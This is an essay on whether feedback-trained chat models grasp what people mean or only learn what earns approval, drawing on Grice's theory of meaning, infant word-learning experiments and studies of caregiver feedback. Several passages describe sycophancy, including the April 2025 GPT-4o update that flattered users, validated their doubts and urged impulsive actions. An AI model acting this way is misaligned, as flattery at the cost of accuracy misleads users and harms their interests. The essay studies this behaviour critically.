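# Can feedback-trained models learn what humans mean rather than what earns approval?

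## What is the difference between grasping what someone means and winning their approval?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text, then learn to converse from judgements of their answers. Developers use this second step, called preference training, to make models helpful. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judgement records only that somebody preferred an answer, so a model could earn good judgements either by working out what people mean or by learning what they tend to reward. These two methods would often produce answers that look the same.

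Suppose someone finishes a first short story, pastes it into a chat window and writes only, "I finally finished it. Here it is." The model can praise the story, criticise it, or ask what the writer would like. If the writer wanted somebody to notice the achievement, the message invited a warm reply about the story, which is very likely also the reply the writer would rate highest. If the message also said that the story goes to a magazine on Friday, most readers would take it as an invitation to find the faults while there is still time. The writer may still prefer, when reading the reply, to hear that the story is wonderful, and may give that reply a thumbs-up. Asking first is often safe, but a writer who has already made the wish plain must then repeat it, and may rate the reply lower for seeming evasive.

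Models can misjudge what people want by offering criticism nobody asked for or by giving only praise when asked for an opinion. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote messages in which people share something they have made and want it acknowledged. One small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, offered unrequested feedback on about a third of them. To a person with a short story, it offered to read it and "provide feedback if you're willing to share". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example of the opposite error. A user asks for an opinion of a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room late at night. The approved reply admires the poem's specificity, suggests a sensory detail, mentions that the lines do not follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern and checks what the writer was going for. The rejected reply contains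 only the admiration. A gentle critique suits the haiku's author, who asked for an opinion, but not Kwon's storyteller, who did not, so a model that always praises or always critiques will fail some users.

### What a speaker means

The standard account of what it is to mean something comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished two uses of the word "mean" in *Meaning* (1957). Spots mean measles only if the patient actually has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake. This second kind of meaning depends on somebody's intention, and Grice spends most of the paper trying to identify which intention.

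Grice held that to mean something, a speaker must intend to produce an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates this with an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at night. She intends you to believe that your own lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because you recognise her intention. Simply intending to make someone believe something is not enough. A person who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect that man, but has not told the detective anything. It is also not enough to want the audience to notice the intention. Herod openly wants Salome to believe that John the Baptist is dead when he presents her with John's head, but seeing the head is enough to convince her.

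Grice also rejected the idea that meaning is a matter of conditioning. People learn to conclude that a man putting on a tailcoat is going to a dance, but the man has not told them so. Similarly, a special grunt would not mean "blush" merely because some oddly built listener blushed on recognising it and the intention behind it. For the audience, recognising the intention has to be "a reason and not merely a cause". Grice was not writing about machines, but the point also applies to a model that praises every manuscript. Its reply may be exactly what a proud writer hoped for, even though the writer's intention played no part in producing it.

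Philosophers dispute Grice's requirement that the listener's recognition of the speaker's intention help produce the intended effect. If Rachel has forgotten an acquaintance's name and Roger supplies "Rose", the word alone jogs her memory, whether or not she recognizes his intention. Stephen Schiffer dropped the requirement because of cases like this, while Grice kept it and revised the effect that the speaker aims at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another worry, that people usually understand a sentence at once, without apparent reasoning. It would therefore be unfair to require a model to go through Grice's steps one by one. A more sensible test is whether its answer depends on what the speaker intended.

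Speakers also routinely mean more than they say. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) gives an example in which someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he is doing well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison implies something unstated, perhaps that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation. Listeners work out what is implied by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which for Grice includes being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires. Working out what a speaker means from the words and the situation is usually called pragmatic inference. "It goes to a magazine on Friday" requires the same kind of inference, because the words give a date but the writer probably means "tell me what is wrong with it".

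Communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to get across or bring about by saying something, which may differ from the literal words. Grice limited what "bring about" covers. If a speaker tells someone a fact in the hope that it will lead them to do something further, that further hope is not part of what the speaker meant. The short story's writer may hope to improve one day, but that doesn't make "here it is" mean "teach me". A model that offers lessons anyway may be serving the writer's interest, and Kwon allows that a warm reader may rightly add a gentle note, but the model is not answering the message. A person's interest can thus differ both from what the person meant and from what the person would approve of.

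### How a chat model is made

A developer first trains a neural network on a very large amount of text, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no feedback on its answers. That text is full of people asking for things, hinting at things and getting replies, so a base model may already contain a lot of information about what people want.

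The developer then trains the model to imitate good answers, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Next, raters, who may be people or models standing in for them, compare alternative answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. People cannot judge every answer that a long training run produces, so the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answers raters prefer and score them accordingly. Finally, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

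The user's intent itself does not appear anywhere in this sequence. A rater who reads the short story usually didn't write it, so has to guess what the author wanted or simply pick the reply that reads better. That leaves room for approval-seeking, meaning behaviour shaped by what will be rated well, even where that differs from what the person meant or needs.

Training practice in 2025 and 2026 is more mixed than the classic recipe. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes training in which AI-generated judgements replace human ones, because human judgements are hard to collect at scale. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically instead of relying on judgements of taste. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that these checks don't settle what else to reward, such as style or length. For open-ended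 tasks, developers increasingly write a rubric of explicit criteria and have a model judge score each one. The training signal then depends heavily on how good the judge is.

The word "human" in RLHF can be misleading. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, has a stage called RLHF that involves no new human judgements. Its developers used an existing reward model to score the chat model's answers to prompts from a public dataset, left that dataset's preference labels out of the training, and added a penalty for length. Any human approval in that stage comes indirectly, through the reward model.

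Developers have also added written principles. OpenAI first published its principles in *Introducing the Model Spec* and planned to use them as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF. By 2025 it was training its models to follow the document, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarifies, among other things, how a model should handle a false premise. Some of the principles concern intent. Under the 2025 version, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question. It should ask what the user has in mind when they want help with a Valentine's card to a husband, but if they ask about colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and state that assumption.

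With these additions, the problem is now worst for requests that have no tests, such as writing a short story. Flattery does not make faulty code pass its tests, but the reward for a story still depends on a person's or a model's opinion of it.

### Representing an intent, acting on it and having a reason to serve it

Saying that a model "understands what you mean" could mean any of three things. The first is that the model represents the intent, meaning that its internal state carries information about what the person wants. The second is that the model acts on the intent, so that its answer changes when the intent changes. The third is that training rewards serving the intent, in the sense that answers that serve it reliably earn more reward than answers that merely please.

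Kwon offers unusually direct evidence that a model can represent what someone means without reliably acting on it. The experiment used pairs of messages that ended identically, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but opened differently. In one version the sender was proud and rarely shared anything, and in the other the sender asked for blunt criticism. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, told the two intents apart perfectly in all six open models, even on phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance. Yet when the sender wanted acknowledgement, three of the six models gave it only 57 to 65 per cent of the time. The models were small and the messages came from templates, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current systems. But even a few such models are enough to show that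 finding an intent represented in a model does not establish that the model will act on it.

A high score doesn't show that a model represents the sender's intent either. Another of the six models, Phi-3.5-mini, gave acknowledgement 93 per cent of the time when the sender wanted it. That could reflect better use of the intent or, as Kwon concedes, a weaker inclination to offer feedback. A model that never criticised anything would score 100 per cent.

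Neither a model's internal representations nor its good behaviour settles what its training rewarded. Kwon's probe was 99 per cent accurate on the base versions of two of the models, before any training on feedback, so preference training cannot explain the representation. Good behaviour is also weak evidence, because a model rewarded for pleasing people will give the right answer whenever the pleasing answer is the one they meant to ask for. Even rewarding the right behaviour may not produce it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect its own principles.

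An episode from April 2025 shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on its rewards. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, with several changes that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users in small trials seemed to like the updated model, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. Nothing in its account suggests that the model had become worse at inferring what people meant.

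This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means seeking the user's approval by agreeing, flattering or yielding in a way that sacrifices accuracy or the user's interest. Praise for a good story is not sycophantic, because it is accurate. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built this distinction into an automatic classifier that checked, among other things, whether praise was in proportion to merit and whether the model was willing to push back. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. A low rate would not establish that a model grasps what people mean, because a reply can miss the point of a message without being sycophantic, as the unrequested critique of the short story does.

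A researcher needs a conflict case to tell understanding from approval-seeking. This is a test in which grasping the meaning and following the rewarded cue lead to different responses. The story bound for a magazine would work if the researcher knew what the writer meant independently of any rating, and knew that training had favoured praise. Kwon's pairs meet the first condition because the intent is fixed in advance. They do not establish what the six models' training had rewarded, so the failures show a habit that overrides the intent but not where the habit came from. Conflict cases can also stop being informative. Once a developer rewards balanced criticism of haiku, a model that supplies it may only be following a rewarded cue, as the flatterer did.

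Psychologists who study infants and great apes faced this ambiguity long before chat models existed. A one-year-old who says "cup" and receives a cup and a smile may be trying to tell somebody something, or may only have learned that the sound gets a cup. The same is true of a chimpanzee that holds out a hand to a keeper and gets a banana. Neither can explain what it is doing, so researchers design situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. For instance, they name one object while the child is looking at another, in studies related to joint attention (two individuals attending to the same thing, each aware that the other is attending to it too). Infants and apes are not trained on internet text, and nobody adjusts their brains after each gesture, so the results do not transfer directly to models, though the experimental designs might.

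## How do infants work out what a word refers to?

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a speaker of an unknown language saying "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. He used the example to show how little we can learn about a word's meaning from hearing it once in one situation. "Gavagai" may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean "running", "white", "dinner" or some part of the rabbit. Pointing doesn't settle the meaning either, because anyone who points at the rabbit also points at its fur.

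Infants face this puzzle without a first language to fall back on, yet most say their first words at around twelve months. Psychologists explain this in two main ways. On the social account, infants use gaze, gesture and the course of events to work out what the speaker is referring to, so learning a word is an early form of pragmatic inference. On the associative account, infants register which sounds go with which sights, and learn the correct pairings because those recur. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in everyday life, because a parent who says "cup" is often looking at the same cup as the child.

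Since the early 1990s, psychologists have therefore built conflict cases, in which the speaker means one thing and the simple co-occurrence of word and object points to another. These cases test for a shortcut based on co-occurrence, not approval, because the experimenters did not teach the words by rewarding correct answers. Whether parents' praise teaches children to talk is a separate question.

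### Joint attention in the first year

The review *Meaning as mentalization* notes that four-month-olds already follow another person's gaze. They may do this without understanding that the other person sees something, because they may only have learned that interesting things turn up where faces turn. Stronger evidence of joint attention comes at roughly nine to twelve months, when infants start to look from a toy to an adult's face and back, as if to check that the adult is attending to the toy too. They also begin to point. By twelve months, according to *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* (Pomiechowska and Csibra, 2022), infants point at things they want to tell people about or learn about, and they expect an adult who points to be pointing at an object.

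An infant with these skills may still not use them to learn words. One-year-olds expect a familiar word such as "cup" to refer to the same object as a pointing gesture made at the same time, but they already know what that word means. Luchkina and Waxman (2021) conclude from the wider literature that infants start to treat words as referring to things, including things out of sight, around their first birthday, and do so more reliably by their second. Most of the conflict experiments test children between those two birthdays or just after the second.

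### Conflict cases for word learning

In the simplest conflict, an adult names one toy while the infant is looking at another. Dare Baldwin found in 1991 that infants aged 16 to 19 months do not then attach the word to the toy they are looking at, although they would if they only associated sounds with sights. In *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference* (1993), Baldwin studied how the ability to avoid this error changes with age. Forty-eight infants in three age groups heard new names for new toys. The experimenter sometimes looked at and named the toy the infant was already looking at, and sometimes a different one. Half of the infants were then asked questions such as "Where's the peri?" The other half were asked "Where's the one you like?", to check that infants were not just choosing a favourite.

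When the experimenter had named a toy the infants were not looking at, only the oldest group, aged 18 to 19 months, chose it correctly. The youngest, aged 14 to 15 months, failed to retain a new word even when the experimenter named the toy they were looking at. Their failure in the harder case is therefore little evidence that they misunderstood where the experimenter was looking, since they may have understood and then forgotten the word.

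*Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions* (Tomasello and Akhtar, 1995) describes another version of Baldwin's experiment, in which an adult looked into a bucket while saying a new word. The infants could not see what was inside, and they got another toy before the one in the bucket appeared. They still learned the word as the name of the toy in the bucket. Linking the word to the first toy they saw after hearing it would have led them to the wrong toy, though a child could perhaps succeed by remembering that the word and the right toy were both associated with the bucket.

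Another way to test association is to keep the pairing of word and object but remove the speaker's attention. In *Infants' Reliance on a Social Criterion for Establishing Word-Object Relations*, Baldwin and colleagues (1996) let infants examine a single new toy while they heard a name for it. In the "coupled" condition, the speaker sat in view and attended to the toy. In the "decoupled" condition, the voice came from someone out of view. The word and the toy coincided equally often in both conditions, so a learner that only counted coincidences would have done equally well in both. But infants of 18 to 20 months later showed a stable link between the word and the toy only in the coupled condition. A visible, attentive adult may still make any lesson more memorable, whatever the infant thinks the adult is doing.

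Two-year-olds can learn a new word without the speaker's gaze to guide them at the moment of naming. In experiments reported in *Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts* (Tomasello and Barton, 1994), an adult told 24-month-olds "Let's go twang it" and then performed two actions, one on purpose and one clumsily, as if by accident. The children learned "twang" as the name of the deliberate action, even when the accident came first. In another study, the adult announced "Let's find the gazzer" and searched among five unfamiliar objects. Sometimes she found it at once, with obvious glee, and sometimes she first picked up two others and rejected them with obvious disappointment. The children learned the word equally well either way.

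Children can learn a new word without seeing the adult show glee at the object it names. In Akhtar and Tomasello's version of the experiment, the children already knew which nameless objects were in which hiding places. The adult used a new word to say which object she was going to find, but the toy barn where it was hidden was locked. The children did not see the object again until the test, yet they still picked it out as the thing she had named. This largely rules out the associationist explanation that glee makes an object stand out, so the child attaches the word to the most exciting thing around. A later study repeated the result with 18-month-olds.

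Quine's puzzle also concerns what kind of thing a word refers to. Tomasello and Akhtar tested this with 36 two-year-olds, a third of whom were controls and heard no new word in the lesson. For the rest, an adult cried "Modi!" just as an unusual object dropped down a chute or shot into the air from a catapult. Some children had already played with the object in other ways for two minutes, so only the action was new. Others had seen the same action with familiar objects, so only the object was new. Both groups then heard the word in the same situation, but each took it to mean whichever was new to them, the object or the action. The researchers inferred that children expect adults to use new words for whatever is new in the conversation.

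Children may instead attach a word to whatever they are attending to, and new things attract attention. Samuelson and Smith (1998), in *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, raised this objection to a related experiment by Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello. In that experiment, 24-month-olds played with four nameless objects, but an adult joined in with only three. When she later looked towards all four and exclaimed "There's a modi!", the children took the modi to be the object that was new to her. Samuelson and Smith tested 48 children aged 18 to 28 months on a similar task. This time the adult was there for all the objects, and one stood out only because the children had played with it in a different place. The children tended to choose that object, although it was no newer to the adult than the others. Samuelson and Smith concluded that "mundane" processes of memory and attention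 could produce the original result.

Diesendruck and colleagues replied in 2004 that taking a child somewhere special to play with a toy is a deliberate act, which the child may reasonably treat as a hint. In their version of the experiment, two-year-olds chose the odd object out when the adult had changed the setting on purpose, but not when it had changed by accident. Attention alone does not easily explain that difference, since both changes made the object distinctive.

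Later experimenters could measure attention directly. Pomiechowska and Csibra used an eye tracker in four experiments, each with 16 infants aged 12 months. The infants watched two unfamiliar objects on a screen. A hand pointed at one, and a voice said, in Hungarian, something like "A mize. Wow, a mize!" A few seconds later the voice asked either for the mize or for something with a name the infants had never heard. The researchers scored looking from −1 (only at the other object) to 1 (only at the object the hand had pointed at). In the first second after the question, the average was 0.34 for the word they had just heard and −0.29 for the unknown word. The infants had evidently linked the first word to one object, and they seem to have guessed that a different word went with the other.

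When the hand grasped the object instead of pointing at it, this pattern disappeared, and infants looked somewhat more at the grasped object whichever word they heard. They had attended to the objects equally during the naming in both experiments, so the grasp had made the object interesting without leading infants to take the word as its name. In a third experiment the voice spoke before the hand moved, and a grasp then worked about as well as a point. Pomiechowska and Csibra suggest that speech addressed to infants marks the action that follows as communication, though the new order of events may itself have made it easier to link the word to the object.

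The samples were small, and the response after pointing lasted only about a second. The infants also had to remember each word for only a few seconds, which may be why they succeeded at twelve months when Baldwin's 14-month-olds had not. The results also don't require infants to think about minds. Pomiechowska and Csibra argue that infants can classify an action as communicative from cues such as eye contact and tone of voice, without reasoning about what the other person believes or wants. If so, a one-year-old can find the right referent without recognising an intention in Grice's sense.

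### What co-occurrence can teach

Infants seem to understand some words before they show much sign of reading intentions. Many psychologists held that infants could not learn words until about nine or ten months, when they begin to treat people as having goals. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, tested 33 infants of about that age or younger. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and saw pairs of pictures, such as a banana and some hair, while the parent named one of them. Of the 33 infants, 26 looked at a picture more, on average, when the parent named it than when the parent named the other picture. The difference was only about seven percentage points. The parents did not expect this result; their most common answer on a checklist of 395 words was that their child knew none of them.

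Bergelson and Swingley left open whether six-month-olds can already grasp what adults are referring to or can learn words before they have that ability. Performance hardly changed until about 14 months and then improved markedly, which the researchers tentatively attributed to growing linguistic knowledge and social skill. The early comprehension may be fragile, since *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants* found it only with additional frequency cues.

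Given enough occasions, an infant could learn a word without knowing what anyone means by it. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* points out that children are not limited to a single scene, as in Quine's problem. If a child hears "ball" once in front of a ball and a shoe, and later in front of a ball and a cup, only the ball fits both occasions. Linda Smith and Chen Yu tested this strategy, called cross-situational learning, in 2008. They showed infants of 12 and 14 months two objects at a time and played two new words, with no hint about which word went with which object. The infants later looked longer at the objects that had consistently accompanied each word. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023) traces a large body of later work to this study and its counterpart with adults.

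A kitchen has many more objects to keep track of than a screen showing two. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested the strategy on what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that the child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about one per cent of the child's waking hours. They gave a neural network still frames from the video and transcripts of what people were saying. Training made the network's numerical codes for a frame and an utterance more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they had not. The researchers built in no rules about what words can mean and no model of the speaker.

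They then gave the network a word and four images, one of which matched. On 22 everyday concepts it chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When they shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched their frames, accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent, so the network had learned from co-occurrence. With pictures of single objects on a white background, which looked quite unlike the child's home, its accuracy was 34.7 per cent across 64 concepts, which is above chance but far from knowing most of the words.

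One of the network's mistakes resembles the error that Baldwin's experiments tested for. People mentioned hands mostly when the child was playing with sand, and the network linked "hand" to sand. An infant who noticed what the speaker was attending to could avoid this mistake. Vong and colleagues also acknowledge that the child's own actions, attention and social engagement contributed to the network's success. A head camera records what the child has turned towards, and the child may have turned because an adult was pointing. So although the network had no social understanding, it learned from recordings of a child who was already developing some.

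Later work suggests that the result isn't specific to one child or one method. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the approach to three children, with about seven times as much data. The models again learned words, although accuracy varied from child to child. The original network had gone over its recordings repeatedly, which no infant can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) presented the stream only once, in order, and the model still learned which words went with which things.

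*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best network reached 81.6 per cent on a four-picture test of 60 common objects, but it used a vision system already trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Networks whose vision came only from the children's recordings did far worse, even when the test pictures came from such recordings. A learner that already sees well enough can apparently learn the names of objects from which words and objects occur together, but this does not explain how it comes to see that well.

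Most of what the children heard was also of little use for learning nouns. An AI model compared each utterance with its matching frame and classified only 10 per cent as referring to something visible. Checks by human raters suggested the true figure was about 16 per cent. Training on only that 10 per cent raised accuracy to 88.8 per cent, and removing it from the full set greatly reduced accuracy. Nobody sorts the utterances for children in advance, but children who can tell what a speaker is attending to can do some of the sorting themselves. Frank and colleagues note that toddlers who are more sensitive to social cues tend to learn words faster. Timing may also help, since Trueswell and colleagues (2016) found that people became worse at identifying a parent's word when the researchers shifted its timing by only one or two seconds.

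The networks also began to learn from small amounts of data and then improved gradually, whereas children show only traces of word knowledge in infancy and then learn much faster in their second year. Frank and colleagues can only speculate about why, and better social inference is one candidate alongside better memory, attention and vision. *Learning through processing* (Meylan and Bergelson, 2021) proposes a sequence that would fit this pattern, in which infants begin with "brute-force" association, mainly for concrete nouns, and comprehension then improves across many kinds of word as social insight grows. This seems more plausible than association or social inference alone, because it explains both how a six-month-old can know "banana" and why an 18-month-old follows the speaker's eyes.

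### Two kinds of knowledge from the same lesson

If a child learns in both ways at once, which kind of learning a researcher finds may depend on the test. Bannard and Tomasello (2012) checked this in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* by repeating the coupled and decoupled lessons of Baldwin and colleagues and adding a second measure of what the children had learned.

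Thirty-two German-speaking children, aged about 24 months, each took part in a coupled lesson and a decoupled lesson. At the start, each child saw one experimenter sitting behind a screen with a telephone and heard that she was talking to her grandmother. A second experimenter then sat with the child and showed two unfamiliar toys, one at a time, for 30 seconds each. In the coupled lesson, the second experimenter looked at one of the toys and named it three times ("ein Modi!") while the child attended to it. In the decoupled lesson, she kept quiet, and the experimenter behind the screen, who was watching on closed-circuit television, said the toy's name three times while the child attended to it. Each child therefore heard both names equally often and while attending to the toy, but only the speaker in the coupled lesson was sharing attention to the toy with the child.

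In the pointing test, an experimenter knelt between two screens that showed the two toys and asked the child to show her the modi. In the looking test, the experimenter sat out of sight while a recorded voice asked where the modi was, and a camera recorded the child's gaze for about two and a half seconds before and after the word. The scores below are the share of points or looks that went to the named toy, so a child who had not learned the name would score about 50 per cent.

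| Measure | Name from the adult sharing attention | Name from the hidden speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 64% | 48% |
| Looks before the word | 49% | 46% |
| Looks after the word | 55% | 54% |

Children pointed to the right toy more often than chance only when the adult beside them had named it. But their gaze shifted towards the right toy whether the name came from that adult or from a voice behind a screen. The two shifts, of six and eight percentage points, did not differ reliably. The voice would therefore seem to teach as well as an attentive adult if only gaze were measured, and to teach nothing if only pointing were measured.

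These effects are modest. Even after the coupled lesson, infants pointed to the wrong toy more than a third of the time. The difference in pointing between the two lessons had a standardised size of 0.38, which psychologists usually regard as small to medium. The looking result is even less secure. Bannard and Tomasello report that gaze after the word was above chance with a p-value of 0.04, but this is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

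Meylan and Bergelson observe that pointing takes more planning than looking, so a child might know a word and still fail to point, but this can't fully explain the result because the same children pointed correctly for the other word. Perhaps pointing needs a stronger memory, which the coupled lesson provided. If so, children whose gaze showed a stronger link should also have pointed better after either lesson, but Bannard and Tomasello found that relationship only for the coupled word. They take this as a sign that the lessons left different kinds of knowledge, though they concede that they can't rule out a difference in strength. With 32 children each pointing about four times per lesson, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

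It is also uncertain what children lacked when the speaker was hidden. Sounds often coincide with objects by accident, so a child may need a sign that someone paired the two on purpose. Or the child may need to learn that other people share the word. Bannard and Tomasello also consider whether children who learn a word while interacting with someone use it only when they are interacting again. Two results count against this. The coupled words also affected where children looked in the looking test, when nobody was interacting with them, and children's pointing did not depend on whether they had played with the person asking.

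The design's main weakness is that only one toy in each lesson had a name. A child who looked at that toy on hearing "modi" may have linked it with the sound of speech, and might have looked at it just as readily on hearing another word. Pomiechowska and Csibra's infants did this after seeing a hand grasp an object. What children learned from the hidden speaker may therefore be even further from knowing a word than the gaze scores suggest.

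Bannard and Tomasello recommend using both kinds of measure because each can reveal knowledge that the other misses. The same advice applies to Kwon's language models, because their internal activity distinguished what a sender wanted even when their replies did not follow it. The parallel is loose, since the probe detected information about intent itself, whereas the children's gaze may have reflected only an association.

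How someone learns a word also seems to affect how well they remember it, at least in adults. Trice, Saratsli and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatics and Social Cognition in Learning and Remembering Words*, taught 36 undergraduates 16 new words. For half of the words, the speaker could mean only one new object, and for the other half, the students had to infer which of several possibilities the speaker meant. About ten minutes later, they remembered the inferred meanings better. Students who were better at judging other people's thoughts and feelings remembered more of the inferred meanings, but not more of the others. In a second experiment, the benefit of inference shrank when participants did a social reasoning task before learning the words, but not when they did a similarly demanding task without social reasoning.

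## Does approval teach children to talk?

Children also learn from what happens when they speak. Adults smile, fetch what the children ask for, correct them or ask them to repeat themselves. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that consequences like these teach people to talk. On his account, when a sound brings a good result, the child makes that sound more often.

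Skinner classified utterances by what prompts them and what keeps them going. A mand is roughly a request. A thirsty child says "milk", gets milk, and is more likely to say "milk" the next time she is thirsty. A tact is roughly a label. The child says "doggie" because a dog has walked past, and listeners keep the habit going with attention, a smile or "that's right" rather than with the thing she named. The same word can be either, since a child may say "milk" because she wants some or because she sees some.

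Skinner deliberately left the speaker's intentions out of his definitions of the mand and the tact. Critics later suspected that Nim, a chimpanzee whose teachers rewarded his signs, had learned little more than mands. The tact is the closer parallel to preference training, because a chat model's answer receives a favourable judgement rather than a specific thing it requested, such as a glass of milk.

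The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's account in a 1959 review. Many researchers then came to think that feedback had little or no part in language learning and credited an innate capacity for grammar instead, according to *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025). Evidence from family conversations soon seemed to support this view.

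### What parents approve of

In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published a study of three young children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents. If approval teaches grammar, parents should approve of well-formed sentences more often than faulty ones, but these parents did not. They responded mostly to whether the child's statement was true. When a child said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", the mother answered "That's right". A parent disagreed with a well-formed remark that Walt Disney came on television on Tuesday, because the programme was on another day. Brown and Hanlon noted that such training should produce adults who are truthful but ungrammatical, whereas adults tend to speak grammatically but not always truthfully.

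This is evidence against approval teaching grammar, but it may well teach some vocabulary. Parents who say "that's right" to "doggie" only when there is a dog are doing what Skinner's tact requires. They are also rewarding accuracy, unlike a rater who simply prefers pleasant answers.

Brown and Hanlon also checked whether parents had more trouble understanding the faulty sentences, which would have given the children a practical reason to improve. They found no sign that parents did. Later researchers, who studied more families and looked for subtler reactions than praise or blame, reached a different conclusion.

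### Approval, correction and being understood

A child can learn several things at once from an adult's response. Approval shows that the adult is pleased. Correction gives the child a better way of saying the same thing. The adult's next action is also evidence of whether they understood the child. They might bring the milk the child asked for, or look puzzled and say "Hm?"

Something like approval does shape babbling. In 2003 Michael Goldstein and colleagues asked mothers of eight-month-olds to smile, move closer and touch their babies just after they babbled. Mothers in a comparison group did the same things equally often, but at moments unrelated to the babbling. Only the babies whose babbling brought a response began making more speech-like sounds. In a 2008 study, Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade had mothers respond with speech. Infants of nine and a half months picked up the sound pattern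 of their mothers' speech, such as a consonant followed by a vowel, but only when the mothers spoke just after the babbling. A baby may take a prompt smile as a sign that it has pleased someone or simply that it has got someone's attention, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of approval from that of attention.

Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) studied how parents corrected five children, three learning English and two learning French. The parents seldom told the children they had made a mistake, but they often reformulated a faulty sentence, saying what the child seemed to mean in the conventional way. They did this more often than they repeated sentences that were already correct, and the children often took up the new version in their next turn. To reformulate a sentence, an adult must first work out, at least roughly, what the child means.

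In *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022) looked for signs of understanding on a much larger scale, analysing 367,774 exchanges from transcripts of 326 children aged 10 to 48 months. Each exchange was something the child said, the caregiver's response or silence, and what the child said next. Caregivers were more likely to respond within a second if the child's words were intelligible. The odds that they asked for clarification were roughly three times as high if the words were unintelligible. Children spoke more intelligibly after such a request than before it, and they improved more than they did after other responses.

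Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually garbled utterance tends to be followed by a clearer one. Requests for clarification were rare, at 2,235 in the whole collection, although caregivers can show puzzlement in ways that transcripts don't record. The study measured only the child's next utterance, so it can't show whether any improvement lasted.

A child who corrects a sentence after hearing "Hm?" may already have known the correct form. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". The caregiver didn't supply the missing word, so the child must already have known how to include it. The request may still teach the child which version works better.

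### Rewarding small models for being understood

Researchers cannot ethically withhold one kind of response from a child for years, so several groups have trained small language models as stand-ins. These models usually learn much as chat models do, first by predicting text and then from rewards.

For *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) built a "child" model with about 2.9 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than chat models have. They first trained it to predict some 720,000 words of parents' speech to infants. Google's Gemini then played the parent in 25-turn conversations about scenes such as playing with a bin of textured objects. After each of the child's turns, Gemini also rated how easy the child's words were to understand, from 0 to 100, and this rating was the reward. To prevent inflated scores, the researchers told Gemini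 to rate as a teacher observing the conversation.

The ratings rose over the course of training, and the child model's utterances became slightly more like those of real children. Its grammar did not improve. In a test with made-up words, which included choosing "two wugs" over "two wug", it answered five of 11 items correctly before the reward training and four afterwards. Its accuracy at picking the odd word out of three went from 51 to 52 per cent. It also did not become reliably better at grouping words by part of speech or by meaning.

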